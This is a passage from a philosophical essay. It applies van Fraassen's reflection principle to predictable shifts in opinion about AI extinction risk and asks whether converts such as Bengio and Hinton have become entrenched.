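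Van Fraassen discusses a similar puzzle about a scientist who rejects materialism, the view that everything is physical. The scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. The puzzle is whether he should expect to become a materialist and therefore start believing it now. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should answer that, now that he knows about the deficiency, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. Van Fraassen compares him to people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains, and who learn to wait for more pain before forecasting rain if the condition gets worse. If the deficiency were too strong for the scientist to correct for, his later statements would no longer be his considered opinions, and the principle would not apply to them, just as it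 would not apply to a time when he was dead.

Ruth could make the same promise, but working in a laboratory, unlike having a dietary deficiency, will expose her to reasons. She will examine them one at a time and find most of them good, as Cohen did when he read Quine. The people who went before her presumably also meant to change their minds only for good reasons, and they still left at 10%. Her promise gives little assurance unless she has some method of correction that they lacked.

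On the facts given, I think Ruth and Samuel should hold the same opinion that evening, because they know the same things about both places. Their shared estimate needn't be 30%. If they have reason to think the laboratory persuades people with evidence and the institute with social pressure, they should both move towards 10%. If they think the reverse, they should both move towards 50%. If they can't tell, the coin gives neither of them a reason to move.

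Ruth should be bothered that she can predict which way her opinion will move. As van Fraassen points out, someone who changes her opinions only by taking account of evidence automatically satisfies his principle, so she can never be sure today that tomorrow's evidence will make her calmer. If she were sure, she would already have a reason to be calmer. Suppose instead that half the laboratory's veterans leave with an estimate of 5% and half with 55%, depending on what they find there. Ruth should still expect her own estimate to be 30% on average, and she could trust either result. Hinton and Bengio are mildly encouraging for her, because they show that a career building AI doesn't always lead to the same view.

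Twenty years later, Ruth is at 10%, Samuel is at 50%, and both remember the coin. Splitting the difference and returning to 30% would treat everything they have learned as worthless, so they would do better to find out which observations and arguments each has that the other lacks. They could also look for people who have worked in both places. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, argues that learning about other people's changes of mind can be a reason to inquire further and can provide information about how good the evidence is. If most people who move from the laboratory to the institute become alarmed, and few who move the other way become calm, Ruth has probably missed something.

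Dalrymple has faced this problem in practice. Long conversations with language models made him more hopeful, although he had warned people against such conversations in late 2024. Van Fraassen's title refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would change his judgment. In 2024, Dalrymple regarded the models much as Ulysses regarded the sirens, and he would not have treated his later self as an expert. He may have been too suspicious then, but he can't show that by citing how convincing the conversations were, because he had warned people about their persuasiveness.

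### Whether a convert can become entrenched

Changing one's mind once doesn't protect against entrenchment. It might even make entrenchment worse, because a convert can cite his earlier reversal as proof that he is open-minded. A second reversal would also be harder than the first. He has new colleagues and perhaps a new institute, and people who admired him for admitting one mistake may be less forgiving of another.

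Converts who remain open to evidence should change their views when the evidence changes, in either direction, and should be able to say beforehand what would persuade them. Bengio has done the first, becoming more hopeful about the technical problem once he thought he had a solution. Someone committed to alarm would have resisted that change. Garriga-Alonso repeatedly conceded points to his critics, and Turner still described a serious danger of extinction more than a year after he attacked the arguments for it. None of the three seems to have simply swapped one fixed opinion for another.

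Bengio's more recent writing suggests that his views may have become more fixed. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that cognitive biases were probably still affecting him, and he asked people on both sides, including himself, to avoid overconfidence. He is much firmer in his 2026 open letter, where he writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." This goes further than his remark a year earlier that a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Taken literally, it means that no evidence could change what he recommends unless it brought the risk to zero. But an open letter urging people to resign is poorly suited to careful qualifications, so it may exaggerate how fixed his opinion is.

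Hinton has predicted an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. If nothing of the kind happens and he only moves the date, without lowering his estimate of the danger at least a little, that would suggest his views are entrenched. Bengio will face a similar test when LawZero publishes the mathematics behind its safety guarantee. If other researchers find a flaw in the proof, he will have to decide whether he is still so confident in a method that has his reputation and several hundred million dollars invested in it.
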